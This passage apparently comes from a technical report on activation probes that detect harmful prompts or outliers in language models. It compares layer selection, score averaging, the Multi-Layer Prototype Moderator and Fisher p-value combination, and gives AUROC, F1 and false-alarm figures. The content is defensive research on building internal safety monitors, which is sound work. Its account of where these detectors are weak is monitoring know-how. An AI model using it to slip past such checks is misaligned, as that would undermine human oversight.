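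Choosing among neighbouring layers made little difference. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93, and the best layer scored 0.943. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the middle layer averaged 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer in each combination. The last layer and a random layer both averaged 0.918. A developer who expects a similar pattern and has only 100 validation examples would do better to fix a middle layer in advance, because the possible gain from searching is smaller than the standard error. However, the OLMo2 results show that this default can fail on other models.

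### Averaging scores

Averaging several layers avoids relying on a single choice. LayerMix, the method that Lee, Seo and Lim propose, ranks layers by cross-validation within the training data, trains a separate probe at each of the top five, and averages the predicted probabilities. Its average AUROC was 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer. Because that layer was chosen using the results, its score is biased upward, and the true advantage of LayerMix is probably a little larger than 0.002. Across 25 models and three datasets, LayerMix matched or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 cases.

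The choice of layers to average matters more than their exact number. Using three, seven or ten layers changed the result by at most 0.002, but averaging all layers lowered it to 0.944. Selecting five layers by the standardised distance between the class means gave 0.943, because the selected layers were scattered instead of contiguous.

Joining the activations from several layers into one vector is a poor alternative. At d = 4,096, three layers give 12,288 dimensions, which triples γ. In the same study, logistic regression on three joined layers reached only 0.870, although the fixed choice of an early, a middle and a late layer may account for part of the shortfall.

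Averaging can reduce estimation error only if the layers' errors differ. Suppose five LDA detectors have the same ideal score, and each has an agreement of 0.41 with its own refit. If their errors were independent, their average would have an agreement of about 0.78, and at Δ = 3 the error rate would fall from 17% to 9%. But a developer normally fits every layer on the same examples. If one layer's activations were an invertible linear transformation of another's, LDA without shrinkage would give identical scores at both, and averaging them would not help. The modest gains in practice are consistent with substantial overlap between neighbouring layers.

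### Learned weights in the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator

Chrabąszcz and colleagues call their method the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator. At each layer it models safe and harmful prompts as Gaussians with a pooled covariance, adds a ridge-type correction, and turns the distances into a probability of harm. A logistic model then combines the layers, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. The following F1 scores separate the effect of the covariance from the effect of combining layers:

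| Distance and layers | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, last layer | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Euclidean, several layers | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

The covariance contributes more than the extra layers on every model. With the covariance included, combining layers adds 0.6 to 3.4 points. The single-layer baseline is the last layer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this gain a better single layer would have provided. Mistral gains the most, and its most useful layers are in the middle.

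Chrabąszcz and colleagues fit the Gaussians and learn the layer weights on the same full training set, which can favour layers that merely fit the training examples well. At a layer with no information about harm, LDA without a ridge has an AUROC on its own training examples of about 0.92 at γ = 0.5 and 0.63 at γ = 0.05. A ridge or a large dataset reduces the problem, but a developer with a few thousand prompts should learn the weights from leave-one-out scores or from separate examples.

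### Combining p-values

Without harmful examples, a developer can't rank layers by AUROC or learn weights for combining them. Summing the raw distances is risky because a ridge can put the layers' scores on very different scales, and the layer with the widest spread then dominates the sum. Converting each layer's score to a p-value puts all layers on a common scale.

In 2021, Haroush and colleagues used this idea to build an outlier detector for image networks. It computes a p-value for each layer, then combines them with Fisher's statistic, −2 times the sum of their logarithms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 96.4% of outliers on average, compared with 64.7% for the best single-layer version. The single-layer versions used only layers near the end of the network, so an earlier layer might have done better. Fisher's statistic also did slightly better than the Simes test (95.3%), which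 depends more on the few smallest p-values. This suggests that the evidence was spread over many layers.

Correlation between layers invalidates the textbook threshold for Fisher's statistic. With 32 independent layers, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 64 degrees of freedom, and the cutoff for 1% false alarms is 93.2. If all 32 layers instead gave the same p-value, the statistic would exceed that cutoff whenever the p-value was below 0.23, giving a false alarm rate of 23%. Haroush and colleagues therefore calibrate the combined statistic on held-out data, which makes the false alarm rate valid regardless of the correlation. Calibration doesn't restore the detection power lost to redundant layers, and they attribute weaker results on one network architecture to correlated layers.

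A detector that raises an alarm whenever any layer does has the same problem. If 32 independent layers each have a false alarm rate of 1%, 27.5% of harmless inputs trigger at least one alarm. If the layers always agreed, the rate would stay at 1%, and real models lie somewhere in between. Dividing the 1% target by 32 keeps the overall rate at or below 1% however the layers are correlated, but a conformal threshold that strict needs at least 3,199 calibration examples before it can raise an alarm. A single conformal threshold on a score that combines the layers needs only 99, though a reasonably stable rate takes about a thousand.
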